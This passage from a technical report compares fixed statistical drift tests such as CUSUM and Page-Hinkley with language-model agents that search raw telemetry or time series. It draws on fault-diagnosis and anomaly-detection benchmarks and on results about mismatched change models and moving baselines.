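A checker with raw history works in a loop. It forms a question, writes a query, reads a result of limited size, and uses that result to decide what to ask next. When it has enough evidence, or has used up its budget, it gives a verdict. On day 60 of the second example, a successful search might look like this:

| Query | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All grants, by day | 1–60 | 60 rows, all near 100 |
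| All grants, by granting account | 54–60 | A17 at 190, the others near 10 |
| All grants, by granting account | 1–30 | all accounts near 60 |
| A17's grants, by day | 1–60 | about 2 a day, then a steady rise from day 31 |
| A17's grants, by permission | 54–60 | most are rights to export data |

The decisive query groups the latest week by account. Nothing in the daily totals points to it, so the model has to think of it unprompted. A checker that stops after the totals will report that all is well. The wording of the condition also matters. If the operator asks only whether the company grants permissions at its normal rate, the correct answer on day 60 is yes. To get the checker to notice A17, the operator has to ask something broader, such as whether the pattern of grants is still normal.

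*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real search of this kind. Its data come from applications made of *microservices*, small programs that call one another. In one case, calls from a shopping-cart service to an inventory service had begun to fail. A language model ran 31 queries on the raw telemetry in SQL, the standard database language. It counted failed calls by service and found that the cart was failing. It then searched the logs for errors and found 1,291 lines reporting that the cart could not connect to the inventory service. Finally, it found that the inventory service's own traffic had fallen from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and it correctly named that service as the cause.

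Two statistical methods did badly on the same case because they gave high scores only to metrics that had risen. They ranked the collapse in inventory requests second to last among 373 metrics. A two-sided test would have given it a high score, so the fault lies in the design of these methods, not in statistical testing generally. It also illustrates the problem that worries supporters of raw history, since the designers had not allowed for a service whose requests drop when it fails.

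### Limits on what a search can find

At roughly 40 tokens per record, the 6,200 permission records come to about 250,000 tokens, which some current models could read in full. Larger systems produce far too much data for that. According to *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), half an hour of telemetry from OpenRCA, a widely used set of real software failures, takes up about 2 GB, so any system has to extract some evidence before a model can reason about it. In practice, a checker with raw history therefore also reads summaries, but it computes them during the check and can compute different ones after seeing the results.

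The number of queries is also limited. Bi and colleagues allowed their SQL agent up to 100 calls per case. Raising such a limit may not help much. When they told models to reason for longer, the models ran more queries and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but accuracy rose by only two to four percentage points. Cost is a smaller obstacle than *EviRCA* suggests, at least for one check a day. One of Bi and colleagues' setups reached 85.6% accuracy for about five cents a case, or about $18 a year for a daily check.

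Many operators save storage by *sampling*, which means keeping only a random fraction of the records. If they keep one grant in ten, the daily count has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the scatter is 32% of the mean instead of 10%. Each day then provides about a tenth as much evidence of a rise in the total. By Lorden's formula, a sudden, lasting shift takes about ten times as long to find at the same false-alarm rate. The change in A17 is large enough to show in the sample, with about 19 sampled grants in the last week against an expected 1.4. But a single unusual grant has a 90% chance of being missing from the sample.

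*Downsampling* replaces older records with totals for each hour or day. If the store does this after 30 days, only daily totals remain for the baseline period on day 60. The checker can see that A17 issued 190 grants last week, but it can no longer tell how many A17 used to issue.

*Retention*, how long the store keeps any record, matters most for slow drift. With 30 days of retention, the oldest record on day 60 comes from day 31, when the drift began. The checker can still see A17 rise from about 40 grants in the first week of the window to 190 in the last, but not the earlier rate of 14 a week. Suppose A17 then levels off at 30 grants a day. On day 90 the store covers only days 61 to 90, when A17's count was already flat at the higher level, so a checker that compares the start of the records with the end will find no change.

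Fixed tests have an advantage here because an operator can keep the CUSUM's baseline mean and standard deviation indefinitely in very little storage. An operator who prefers raw history could also save each account's average for days 1 to 30, which takes 50 numbers. That would solve the problem for A17, but it is a precomputed summary, and it helps only with changes that show up in individual accounts.

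### Agents that diagnose faults from telemetry

The best evidence on how well models search raw records comes from benchmarks for *root cause analysis*, the task of finding which part of a system caused a failure. Bi and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested different methods on the same 90 cases from eight public datasets. A method got a case right if the first component it named was a true cause. A random ranking would get 5.5% of cases right.

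| Method | All 90 cases | 10 cases with metrics only | 17 cases with metrics, traces, logs and events |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma, the best statistical method | 38.9% | 80.0% | 17.6% |
| Model with one call and a prepared evidence package | 65.3% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| Model with SQL access to the raw telemetry | 72.8% | 95.6% | 60.1% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the raw files | 77.2% | 85.0% | 70.6% |

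NSigma scores each metric by how many standard deviations it moves. When metrics were the only data, it did slightly better than a model with the evidence package. When logs and other records were also available, it found fewer than one cause in five, probably because much of the evidence was outside the metrics.

The evidence package is the closest equivalent to a precomputed input. Fixed rules selected the metrics that had moved and the relevant log patterns, and the model reasoned about them in a single call. Searching the raw records with SQL added 7.5 points on average across three models. Codex ran on only two of those models, where the package scored about 68%, so Codex's real lead was about nine points. In three runs of each method on the weakest model, the model failed every time on 26% of cases with the package, compared with 14 to 16% for the two searching agents. This suggests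 that the package sometimes left out what the model needed. The comparison did not include *EviRCA*, which might have prepared better evidence.

Stronger models narrowed some gaps but didn't remove them. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.2% with the package and 86.7% with Codex. Stronger models were also more consistent. With the weakest model, each method solved about a third of the cases in some runs but not in others. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger model, that share fell to 7 or 8% for the searching agents.

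Other benchmarks give very different success rates. *ITBench-AA* (2026), from Artificial Analysis and IBM, has 59 tasks, each with a snapshot of a failure in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The model searches the files with shell commands for up to 100 turns and then lists the causes. It scores zero on a task if it misses any cause, and it loses credit for each wrong cause it lists. The top score at launch in May 2026 was 47%. Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%. Longer searches did not reliably produce better answers at launch. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%.

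On the original OpenRCA benchmark, a model must get every requested detail of the failure right, which can include the time, the component and the reason. LLM Stats, a site that tracks scores, lists only one result for it, 34.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 new cases. On average, the models named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases but the exact set of causes in only 20.7%. In 61.5% of cases, they also connected a correct service to the symptom by a path the researchers had verified.

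Results also vary widely across benchmarks from companies that sell diagnostic tools. Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, built with university researchers, has 1,079 incidents and 50 GB of telemetry, and the best models found the cause about 25% of the time. On Edge Delta's *RCA Bench*, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both have perfect scores. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the scoring rule.

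Lu and colleagues studied 5,000 recorded runs to learn why searches fail. Agents that failed tended to turn to unrelated services, repeat shallow queries or ignore decisive evidence they had already found. In one run, the agent reached the service at fault but did not look at its metrics, then went back and blamed a service that was affected by the failure but had not caused it. Adding a component that checked the agent's evidence and reasoning raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the setup. At least some of the failures therefore came from poor searching rather than missing data.

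### Known faults and unannounced drift

All of these scores probably overstate how well a model would notice slow drift, because they measure diagnosis of a known fault, which is easier. Bi and colleagues gave every method the period of the failure, an earlier period for comparison and a list of possible causes. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on log analysis with language models, likewise describes root cause analysis as starting from a known incident, such as an abnormal period. A daily checker has to decide whether anything has changed, and on most days the right answer is no. Every case in the comparison by Bi and colleagues contains a fault, so their results give no false-alarm rate for quiet days.

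Their selection of cases also favours sudden failures. They screened 542 candidates and excluded 69 because the earlier comparison period was not clean and 56 because the telemetry held no evidence of the fault. A slow drift could easily be excluded for both reasons, since it may have begun before the comparison period and may stay within the ordinary scatter for weeks.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is the benchmark most similar to a periodic checker. Every two minutes, it started an agent in a fresh process with its saved notes and the history of alerts, while about 60 overlapping faults occurred over an hour. Nobody told the agent when a fault began. The agent earned equal credit for connecting a fault with its alerts, locating the cause and repairing it. The best method, which used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model once per run, scored 41.3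 out of 100. A program with no language model came second with 33.5. No other method scored above 28, although several could search the telemetry freely.

The best method located the cause of 49% of the faults. Tian and colleagues cite a diagnosis rate of up to 72.6% on SREGym, a benchmark that presents one announced fault at a time. The lack of an announcement explains only part of the difference, because their agents also faced several faults at once, had less than two minutes per run and used fairly cheap models. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, so the experiment did not test whether an agent can notice a change that develops over weeks.

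## Can a language model find a slow trend in raw records?

The fault-diagnosis benchmarks show that models can often trace a sudden failure through raw telemetry. A daily checker has a different task. It has to notice that a count which scatters by about 10 from day to day has been rising by 0.5 a day. Whether a model can do this depends on how it gets the records, and people use "giving the model the raw data" for three quite different arrangements:

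| Arrangement | What the model gets on day 60 | What does the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the prompt | 60 daily counts as text | the model, as it reads and answers |
| A plot | a line chart of the counts as an image | the model, from the shape of the line |
| Access through code | a tool that runs queries and calculations | ordinary code that the model calls |

### What 60 daily counts contain

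The 60 counts contain enough evidence for several simple calculations to detect the rise. In the table below, the standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result, and the last column is the expected result divided by the standard error.

| Calculation on day 60 | Expected result | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 60 minus day 59 | 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.04 |
| Average of the last 7 days minus average of days 1–30 | 13.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
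| Average of days 31–60 minus average of days 1–30 | 7.75 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Slope of a straight line through all 60 days | 0.26 a day | 0.07 | 3.4 |
| Slope of a straight line through days 31–60 | 0.5 a day | 0.21 | 2.4 |

On quiet data, a ratio of 3 or more arises by chance about once in 740 tries, and a ratio of 2.4 or more about once in 120. The line through the last 30 days does worst of the four longer comparisons because it ignores the quiet baseline. A model that reads the counts as text has to reach the equivalent of one of these results without running code.

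### Numbers in the prompt

Early results for this arrangement were poor. Alnegheimish, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can be zero-shot anomaly detectors for time series?*, converted series from 11 datasets to text and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral-7B. Their system, SigLLM, either asked the model directly for the anomalous values or had it forecast the next values and used code to flag where the real series departed from the forecast. They scored both methods with F1, which combines the share of flagged points that are real anomalies with the share of real anomalies that are flagged. Asking directly produced many false alarms, and forecasting scored 135% higher. Deep-learning detectors still did about 30% better than the language models.

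The forecasting method is much better at detecting spikes than drift. By day 60, the previous two weeks of permission counts average about 111, so a reasonable forecast for the day is between 111 and 115. The expected count is 115, and a gap of a few grants is hard to notice when the daily scatter is 10, so each forecast looks about right even as the level keeps climbing.

*Can LLMs Understand Time Series Anomalies?* (Zhou and Yu, 2024) tested four models that accept both text and images, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Most of the series were synthetic and had 1,000 points. When given a series as text, the models did better if code first shortened it to 300 points, even though this discarded data. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their scores. Zhou and Yu concluded that the models could find trivial anomalies, but found no evidence that they could understand subtler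 ones in real data.

Both studies used models that are now old. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reran SigLLM and three other earlier methods with Claude Sonnet 4.6, keeping the original prompts and data formats as far as possible. Even with the newer model, SigLLM averaged an F1 of 31.5 out of 100 on three datasets of web and infrastructure measurements, one of them partly synthetic. Isolation Forest, a 2008 algorithm that uses no language model, averaged 41.5. LLMAD, which also gives the model examples of real anomalies, averaged 46.0, about level with the best neural network in the comparison.

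*TS-Agent* (Liu, Fons and colleagues, 2026) reports one much better result for plain text, on trends. It used a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about synthetic series with known features. Given only the numbers, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each scored an F1 of 0.98 on the trend questions. These models clearly have no general difficulty recognising that a series goes up. But since models of different strength all scored 0.98, the trends were probably easy to see, and the result is weak evidence about whether they could detect a slope of one-twentieth of the daily scatter. The same models scored only 0.35 to 0.48 on structural breaks, where the behaviour of a series changes partway through. The permission drift is closer to that case, since the checker has to separate 30 quiet days from 30 rising ones.

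### Long transcripts and short summaries

Sixty counts take up only a few hundred tokens, so length is a minor problem for a single series. It is a bigger problem if a designer puts months of events in the prompt and expects the model to keep a running tally. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) measured how well models do this, using dialogues of 100 turns. Each turn reported events, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and asked one question about the resulting state, such as how many crates the warehouse held. A program computed the correct answer for every turn.

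The dialogues covered budgets, inventories, laboratory protocols and project milestones. Şenol first tested single questions to find a suitable level of difficulty for each model, because otherwise a fall in accuracy might only mean that later questions were harder. He then ran 30 dialogues per model under two conditions. In one, the model received the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. In the other, it received only the new turn and a summary of the current state, which was always correct because the program computed it.

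| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions did not cause the collapse. In dialogues that stayed easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary. Şenol also ran drift detectors on the quality of the models' answers, but this was separate from the comparison of inputs.

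This result gives some support to precomputed statistics. The program's summary works much like the stored sum of a CUSUM, because the model doesn't have to do the earlier arithmetic. The gap of more than 0.5 is also far too large to be a quirk of the prompts.

The result still applies only loosely to a drift checker. The models are older and smaller than those a company would probably choose now. Şenol tried a stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, and found even his hard questions too easy for it, so frontier models would need a harder test. The summary always contained exactly the state the question asked about, whereas a daily total would not show the state of account A17. The models also had to keep an exact tally, while a drift checker has to judge whether a noisy series has changed.

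The summary also removed the model's own earlier answers, which may have contained errors that later answers built on. A memoryless checker doesn't receive its earlier answers unless a designer stores them and feeds them back. Şenol tested that practice more directly in a second experiment, with 48 maths problems revealed piece by piece. GPT-4o-mini solved 43 when given only the user's messages and 33 when also given its own earlier replies. Mistral-7B fell from 17 to 3. Llama-4 Scout fell from 46 to 41, which could be chance. Designers should therefore be wary of using a checker's past verdicts as its memory.

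### A plot

In Zhou and Yu's 2024 tests, models found anomalies more reliably when the data was plotted as an image than when it was given as text, for nearly every combination of model and anomaly type. The exception was changes in frequency, where GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not benefit from the image.

One of their experiments tested something fairly close to slow drift. They made a set of series in which a rising line becomes steeper for a while, but too slightly for people to see. Five volunteers found none of 20 such changes, compared with an average of 17.2 out of 20 obvious ones. The models scored about as well on this set as on a set with ordinary trend changes, which suggests that their limits differ from those of the human eye. However, the scores on both sets could still be low. The researchers also put added noise in separate datasets, so the subtle change seems to have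 occurred in a clean line, whereas noise hides the rise in the permission counts.

The comparison by Kang and colleagues includes a more recent test of plots, using TAMA, a method that shows the model images of the series. On the same three datasets, TAMA averaged an F1 of only 7.8 when the score counted individual time points, but 52.6 when an alarm within three steps of the start was enough. On a separate, wholly synthetic set, it scored 93.1 on the second measure, the best of five methods. A model that looks at a chart may therefore find roughly where something happened but mark its extent badly. For a daily checker, finding the rough location matters more, because someone can work out the exact dates later. Kang and colleagues warn, though, that the methods differ in more than their use of images.

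A plot is also less raw than it looks, because someone has to choose the range of the vertical axis and whether to draw daily counts or weekly averages. If the chart shows daily counts on an axis from 0 to 200, the permission drift by day 60 covers less than a tenth of the chart's height, and the scatter around it is about as wide. If code first averages the counts by week, the scatter shrinks from 10 to 3.8 and the last point is well above the first four. The drift is much easier to see in the second chart, but mostly because code averaged the counts before the model received the chart.

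### Access through code

The strongest recent systems let the model call numerical tools. Kang and colleagues built one named SAGE, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and splits each series into windows of 400 points. Four copies of the model examine each window, each using its own tools to look for one family of anomalies: unusual points, structural changes, changes in a repeating cycle, or distorted patterns. The copy that looks for structural changes can split a series into trend and cycle, compare segments, and run a CUSUM-based change-point test. Another call to the model weighs the four sets of findings and lists the anomalies, and a further call writes a report.

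SAGE's tools work on the original numbers. The model receives only a compact description, with summary figures and a sample of values rounded to whole numbers, along with charts and the tools' results. It therefore does not have to do precise arithmetic on a long list.

Kang and colleagues tested SAGE on Yahoo S5, which has 367 series, some of real web traffic and the rest synthetic, and on KPI and WSD, which contain measurements from working web services. To limit the cost, they used only 5% of each KPI and WSD series for testing. They also removed one part of the system at a time. The table gives F1 by individual time points, in percent:

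| Version of SAGE | Yahoo S5 | KPI | WSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.69 | 60.97 | 58.12 |
| Without numerical tools | 34.79 | 44.38 | 56.07 |
| Without charts | 67.33 | 47.83 | 52.97 |

Removing the tools lowered the score on Yahoo S5 by 45 points, more than half of the total. It lowered the score by about 17 points on KPI and by only two on WSD, where removing the charts had a larger effect. The tools helped, but how much depended on the data, and the Yahoo figure alone would exaggerate the effect. Kang and colleagues add that each removal also changed the workflow and the amount of computation, so the differences do not measure the value of the tools alone. They also did not give the same tool results to a program without a language model, which would have shown how much the model itself contributed.

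The choice of model also made a large difference. SAGE's average fell from 66.3 with Sonnet 4.6 to 48.2 with GPT-5.1 and 10.6 with the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. In a supplementary comparison, a simple statistical method scored 53.2 on the same three datasets. It subtracts the trend and the repeating cycle from a series and flags any large deviations that remain. Some of its settings are missing from the records, so its score is less certain, but the result suggests that tools do not guarantee an advantage over plain statistics.

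TS-Agent shows the effect of tools on a weaker model. Here GPT-4o-mini never reads the series. It picks a tool, gets a result, adds it to a log of evidence and decides what to do next. The tools include summary statistics, trend tests and change-point detection, and the system can build a new tool if none of the existing ones fits. On the benchmark with the trend questions, Liu and colleagues report these F1 scores:

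| Feature | GPT-4o-mini reading text | GPT-4o-mini with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anomalies | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Structural breaks | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Seasonality | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Fixed correlation between two series | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Tools nearly tripled the model's score for anomalies but did not improve its score for trends. They modestly improved its score for structural breaks, the feature most like the permission drift. The model did worse on fixed correlations with tools, so it can get even a question with a standard formula wrong if it picks an unsuitable tool or misreads the result.

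TS-Agent also rejects an answer if the logged results do not support it. Liu and colleagues justify this check by citing earlier work by other researchers, in which language models correctly answered 78 to 92% of questions about a single series without seeing it, because the wording made one answer more plausible. A checker whose instructions mention a planned round of hiring could similarly explain away a rise before looking at any counts.

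*AnomaMind* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to mark suspicious regions on a chart. The model then calls tools that measure unusual values and abrupt changes in those regions, and a smaller model trained for the task decides where each anomaly begins and ends. The full system scored an F1 of 0.891 on Yahoo data and 0.855 on IOPS, a set of service and machine measurements. A version trained to predict anomalies directly, without tools, scored 0.526 and 0.283. A version with tools but no special training scored 0.848 and 0.761. Most of the improvement therefore came with the tools, although the versions also differed in other ways.

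The two studies do not show which system is better. Both tested an earlier system, TSAD-Agents, on Yahoo data, where it scored an F1 of 32.0 out of 100 in one study and 71.9 in the other. The studies used different test portions and different ways of averaging, so scores from different tables are not directly comparable.

### Benchmarks made of spikes

Most of these scores are weak evidence about slow drift because the benchmarks contain so little of it. One annotator on the SAGE project classified 300 anomalies from the test data. Of these, 251 were unusual points, 39 were lasting jumps in the average, 10 were changes of pattern, and none was a change of trend. The result for the simple method that scored 53.2 reflects the same bias. It beat most of its competitors even though it subtracts the trend before looking for anomalies, which would remove most of a slow drift.

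The systems also reflect how the benchmarks are scored. SAGE's instructions to the model say that usually fewer than 5% of points are anomalous and that the intervals it reports must not be too long, but on day 60 the permission drift covers half of the series. AnomaMind takes its reference values for normal behaviour from the whole test series, including data after the point being examined. A daily checker has no later data. If it used all 60 counts as its reference, the drift would raise the supposed normal level from 100 to about 104.

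Kang and colleagues did include some slow trends in a separate test with 156 synthetic series. Each trend starts halfway through its series and rises by 0.05 standard deviations per step, the same slope as in the permission example. But if these series filled SAGE's usual window of 400 points, the trend rose for 200 steps and ended ten standard deviations above its start. The permission count is only 1.5 standard deviations above its baseline by day 60. The published result combines slow trends with sudden jumps and changes in variability. Across that group of 60 series, the responsible copy of the model marked an interval overlapping the true one in 82% of cases. The share for slow trends alone could be well above or below that.

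None of these six studies reports how often a current frontier model finds a slow trend in noisy data and how often it detects one that is not there. Newer models may do considerably better than Sonnet 4.6, given how much SAGE's score varies with the model.

A direct test would not be difficult to build. A researcher could generate several hundred 60-day series, put the permission drift in half of them, and ask a model which ones had changed. The model's results could then be compared with those of the CUSUM with a slack of 5 and a threshold of 50, which raises an alarm by day 60 in at least 89% of series with the drift and about 6% of quiet ones. The researcher would have to test text, plots and code separately, since the three give such different results elsewhere.

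### Who chooses the statistic

A checker that uses code to analyze raw history also ends up reading summaries. For such a checker, the dispute between precomputed statistics and raw history is about who chooses the statistic, and whether they choose it before or after seeing the data.

AnomaMind offers some evidence in favour of letting the model choose as it goes. Tao and colleagues compared three ways of selecting tools, with these F1 scores:

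| How the system chose its tools | KPI | WSD | IOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.423 | 0.455 | 0.392 |
| By fixed rules | 0.574 | 0.635 | 0.712 |
| By the model, in response to earlier results | 0.606 | 0.805 | 0.855 |

The model's choices beat the fixed rules by a wide margin on WSD and IOPS and by a small one on KPI, while adding less than half a tool call per case on average. Random selection scored low, so variety alone did not produce the gain. But the researchers wrote the fixed rules themselves, and better rules might have narrowed the gap. F1 also does not measure how often the system would raise an alarm on a quiet day, when letting the model choose the statistic freely does the most harm.

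Trying many calculations and reporting only the most striking one can mislead, just as a search through 50 accounts will sometimes turn up an odd one by chance. A similar problem arises if the model studies the counts and then picks the date when a change seems to have begun. If the date is fixed in advance, the counts before and after it will differ by at least about two standard errors, in either direction, 5% of the time by chance. The econometrician Donald Andrews showed in 1993 that if the analyst may pick the most favourable date from the middle 70% of a long series, the threshold must rise to nearly three standard errors to keep the false-alarm rate at 5%. A model that picks its date after looking at a chart and still uses a threshold of two will therefore report changes well over 5% of the time in data with no real change.

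Statisticians can correct for a search when they know every calculation the analyst might have tried. There is no such list for a model with a query tool, and each query depends on the last result. The designer therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate by running the whole procedure on quiet data. The checker would have to complete about 2,800 independent quiet runs without an alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarms are no more frequent than the CUSUM's one in 930 days. Those runs would cost about $140 at five cents each, which is roughly what one of the cheaper fault-diagnosis setups cost per case. The designer would have to repeat them whenever the model or its instructions changed.

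## What a fixed test misses when its drift model is wrong

A CUSUM has a known false-alarm rate because its designer decides in advance what to measure, what normal days look like and what kind of change to look for. If one of those decisions is wrong, the test may detect drift more slowly than planned or raise more false alarms. The table gives an example of each error for the upward CUSUM on daily permission grants, with a slack of 5 and a threshold of 50.

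| Assumption | Case that breaks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stream: the drift shows in the daily total | account A17 gains what the other accounts lose | alarms occur only by chance |
| Direction: the count rises | the count falls to 80 because people grant rights outside the system | the sum stays near zero |
| Size: a rise of about 10 | a lasting rise of 4 | average wait of 60 days instead of 10 |
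| Shape: a steady change in the mean | 25 extra grants every Friday | the expected sum reaches 20 and is back at zero by Tuesday |
| Independent days | neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.3 | a false alarm roughly every 100 days instead of every 930 |
| No season | a busy week each quarter, with 15 extra grants a day | a false alarm on the sixth day of each busy week |
| Correct baseline | the true mean is 101.8 and the code uses 100 | a false alarm about every 220 days |

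Most of these run lengths come from Siegmund's approximation for normal counts, but the figure of 100 days is a rougher estimate. With a correlation of 0.3, if one day has 10 more grants than average, the next tends to have 3 more than average. High days therefore cluster, and a cluster pushes the sum up much further than scattered high days would.

A test that assumes the wrong stream, direction, size or shape for a change takes longer to detect it, but this mistake does not cause false alarms. A wrong model of normal days changes the false-alarm rate and can also delay detection.

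The Friday pattern also shows that the CUSUM is not the better test for every shape of change. A typical Friday count is now 125, and random variation puts about three in ten Friday counts over the single-reading limit of 130, so the single-reading check would find this change in about three weeks.

### Changes smaller than half the design size

For normal counts and a test designed to find a shift of d (10 grants a day in the example), the daily log ratio is

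```
(d / sd^2) * (x_t - mean - d/2)
```

If the mean really rises by r, then x_t − mean averages r, so the average daily addition is

```
(d / sd^2) * (r - d/2)
```

This is positive only if r exceeds d/2. In units of grants, the sum gains r − 5 a day on average. With a permanent rise of 4, it loses 1 a day, and the floor at zero repeatedly stops it from falling further.

| Lasting rise in the mean | Average daily change before the floor | Average wait for an alarm | Extra grants by then |
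|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +5 | 10 days | about 100 |
| 7.5 | +2.5 | 17 days | about 130 |
| 5 | 0 | 38 days | about 190 |
| 4 | −1 | 60 days | about 240 |
| 2.5 | −2.5 | 142 days | about 355 |

For the two smallest rises, the alarm depends on a chance run of high days to push the sum past 50. Such runs are more common when the mean is higher. Standard tables for the two-sum version list a similar wait of 139 observations for a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation.

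Detecting a gradual rise depends less on the choice of d, because the rise passes through every size as it grows. Even a rise of 0.1 a day reaches the slack after 50 days and, without noise, triggers the alarm 82 days after it starts.

Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, give a more general rule, which also covers changes other than a shift in a normal mean. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* D(P‖Q), which is the average log ratio of P's probability to Q's when the data really come from P. Let A be the alarm threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio. When A is large, the average delay is at most about

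```
log A / ( D(true || baseline) - D(true || assumed) )
```

The first divergence measures how much the changed data differ from data before the change, and the second measures how far the designer's guess about the change is from the truth. For normally distributed counts, the first minus the second equals the average daily addition given above, so the half-shift rule is a special case of the formula.

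Wu and Yang simulated pairs of measurements whose correlation rose from 0 to 0.5. The formula predicts that detection takes about 7% longer with a guess of 0.4 than with a correct guess, and about 27% longer with a guess of 0.3. The simulated delays followed the same order. Moderate errors in the guess therefore add only modest delay, as long as the difference in the formula stays well above zero.

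The false-alarm guarantee holds even if the designer guesses wrong about the change. Whatever distribution the designer assumes for the changed data, the ratio of its probability to the baseline probability averages exactly 1 on baseline days. Wu and Yang use this to prove that the mean time to a false alarm is at least A, provided the baseline distribution is right. In the example, A is e⁵, so the guarantee is about 148 days, and the actual mean is 930.

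### A mistaken proof of infinite delay

Wu and Yang state that the average delay is infinite when the difference between the two divergences is negative, as it is for a rise of 4. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026) rightly dispute the proof in *Many Steps into One*.

The proof treats a CUSUM as a set of separate tests, one starting each day and never resetting. The CUSUM alarms when the first of them does. If the drift in the sum is negative, each separate test has some chance of never alarming, so its average delay is infinite. Wu and Yang conclude that the earliest alarm also has an infinite average delay, but this doesn't follow, because the average delay of the earliest alarm can be much smaller than the smallest of the separate averages. In practice, when the CUSUM rises but falls short of the alarm threshold, it returns to zero and starts again, and one of these rises eventually reaches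 the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues give a counterexample from their own subject, AI agents that store and reuse answers. A counter tracks whether a stored answer has gone out of date. It adds one for each failure, subtracts one for each success and never falls below zero. If a good answer fails 5% of the time, this counter is the ideal test for detecting a rise to 95%. If the rate instead rises to 25%, the sum tends to fall. Without the floor at zero, it would have a 98.8% chance of never reaching an alarm threshold of 4. With the floor, the counter does eventually raise an alarm, but the average delay is 232 uses, or 2,172 with a threshold of 6.

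A reader can confirm by hand that the delay is finite, which matters because Zhou and colleagues disclose that they used AI assistants to draft their proofs. Four failures in a row always take the counter to 4. At a failure rate of 25%, any block of four uses has a 1 in 256 chance of being all failures, so the average wait is at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 uses.

Their theorem describes how the delay grows as the designer raises the mean time to a false alarm, now called A. The delay grows in proportion to log A if the sum tends to rise after the change, with the square of log A if the sum tends neither to rise nor to fall, and as a power of A if it tends to fall.

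The theorem does not cover normal counts, because their scores have no fixed maximum, but Siegmund's approximation gives the same pattern for them. With a slack of 5 and a rise of 2.5, the delay grows roughly as the square root of A. Raising the threshold enough to make false alarms ten times rarer adds about 5 days to the time needed to detect a rise of 10, but about 360 days for a rise of 2.5.

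Zhou and colleagues also measured the delay that poorly chosen counters cause on real language-model errors, by replaying 156 stored answers that had gone out of date. Two counters modelled on published agent systems left about half of the answers in use at the end, while a CUSUM with properly chosen weights left 2%. The two counters give successes and failures equal weight. They also don't limit the credit that a good record can build up, which is the fault that Spiegelhalter and colleagues warned hospital regulators about. The comparison reflects both faults, but the second may matter more here, because most of these answers had become wrong well over half the time.

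### Baselines that follow the drift

Many monitoring systems compare today's value with a recent average so that nobody has to choose a baseline period. Suppose the code uses the mean of the previous 14 days as its reference. Those days are 7.5 days old on average, so during a rise of 0.5 a day the reference lags behind the count by

```
0.5 * 7.5 = 3.75
```

On day 60, the expected count is 115 and the reference is 111.25. This gap of 3.75 is below the slack of 5, so expected counts alone never raise the sum. A year after the rise began, the count would be about 282, nearly three times the original level, and the gap would still be 3.75. Random variation could still set off an alarm, but a high count adds less lasting evidence than it would with a fixed baseline because it also raises the reference for the next 14 days.

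For a window of w days and a slack of k, the expected sum grows only if the count rises by more than 2k/(w + 1) a day. With a 14-day window and a slack of 5, that threshold is two-thirds of a grant a day. A 30-day window lowers it to about a third, which would make the rise in the example detectable, but the test would still miss a rise of 0.3 a day.

The moving reference also makes sudden jumps harder to detect. If the mean jumps from 100 to 110, the gap starts at 10 and shrinks as the new counts enter the window. The expected sum climbs to 20 within a week and then falls back to zero. With a fixed baseline, the sum would pass 50 on the eleventh day. The same fault kept the slowly changing group of agents within its limits in the study by Helm and colleagues.

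The Page-Hinkley test has a milder version of the problem. Old quiet days keep their weight in its running average, so a count that keeps rising still moves further above that average, and the alarm comes only a few days late.

Page-Hinkley can completely miss a rise that levels off. Suppose that after 30 quiet days the mean jumps by 6 and stays there. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline gains 1 a day on average, so its expected sum passes 50 after about seven weeks. Under Page-Hinkley, the running average has absorbed a sixth of the jump by the sixth day, which leaves a gap of only 5, and the expected sum peaks at about 2.3. A longer quiet history raises the peak, but only to about 28 after 300 days. If an implementation drops or discounts old counts, it behaves more like the 14-day window.

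### Baselines that already contain the problem

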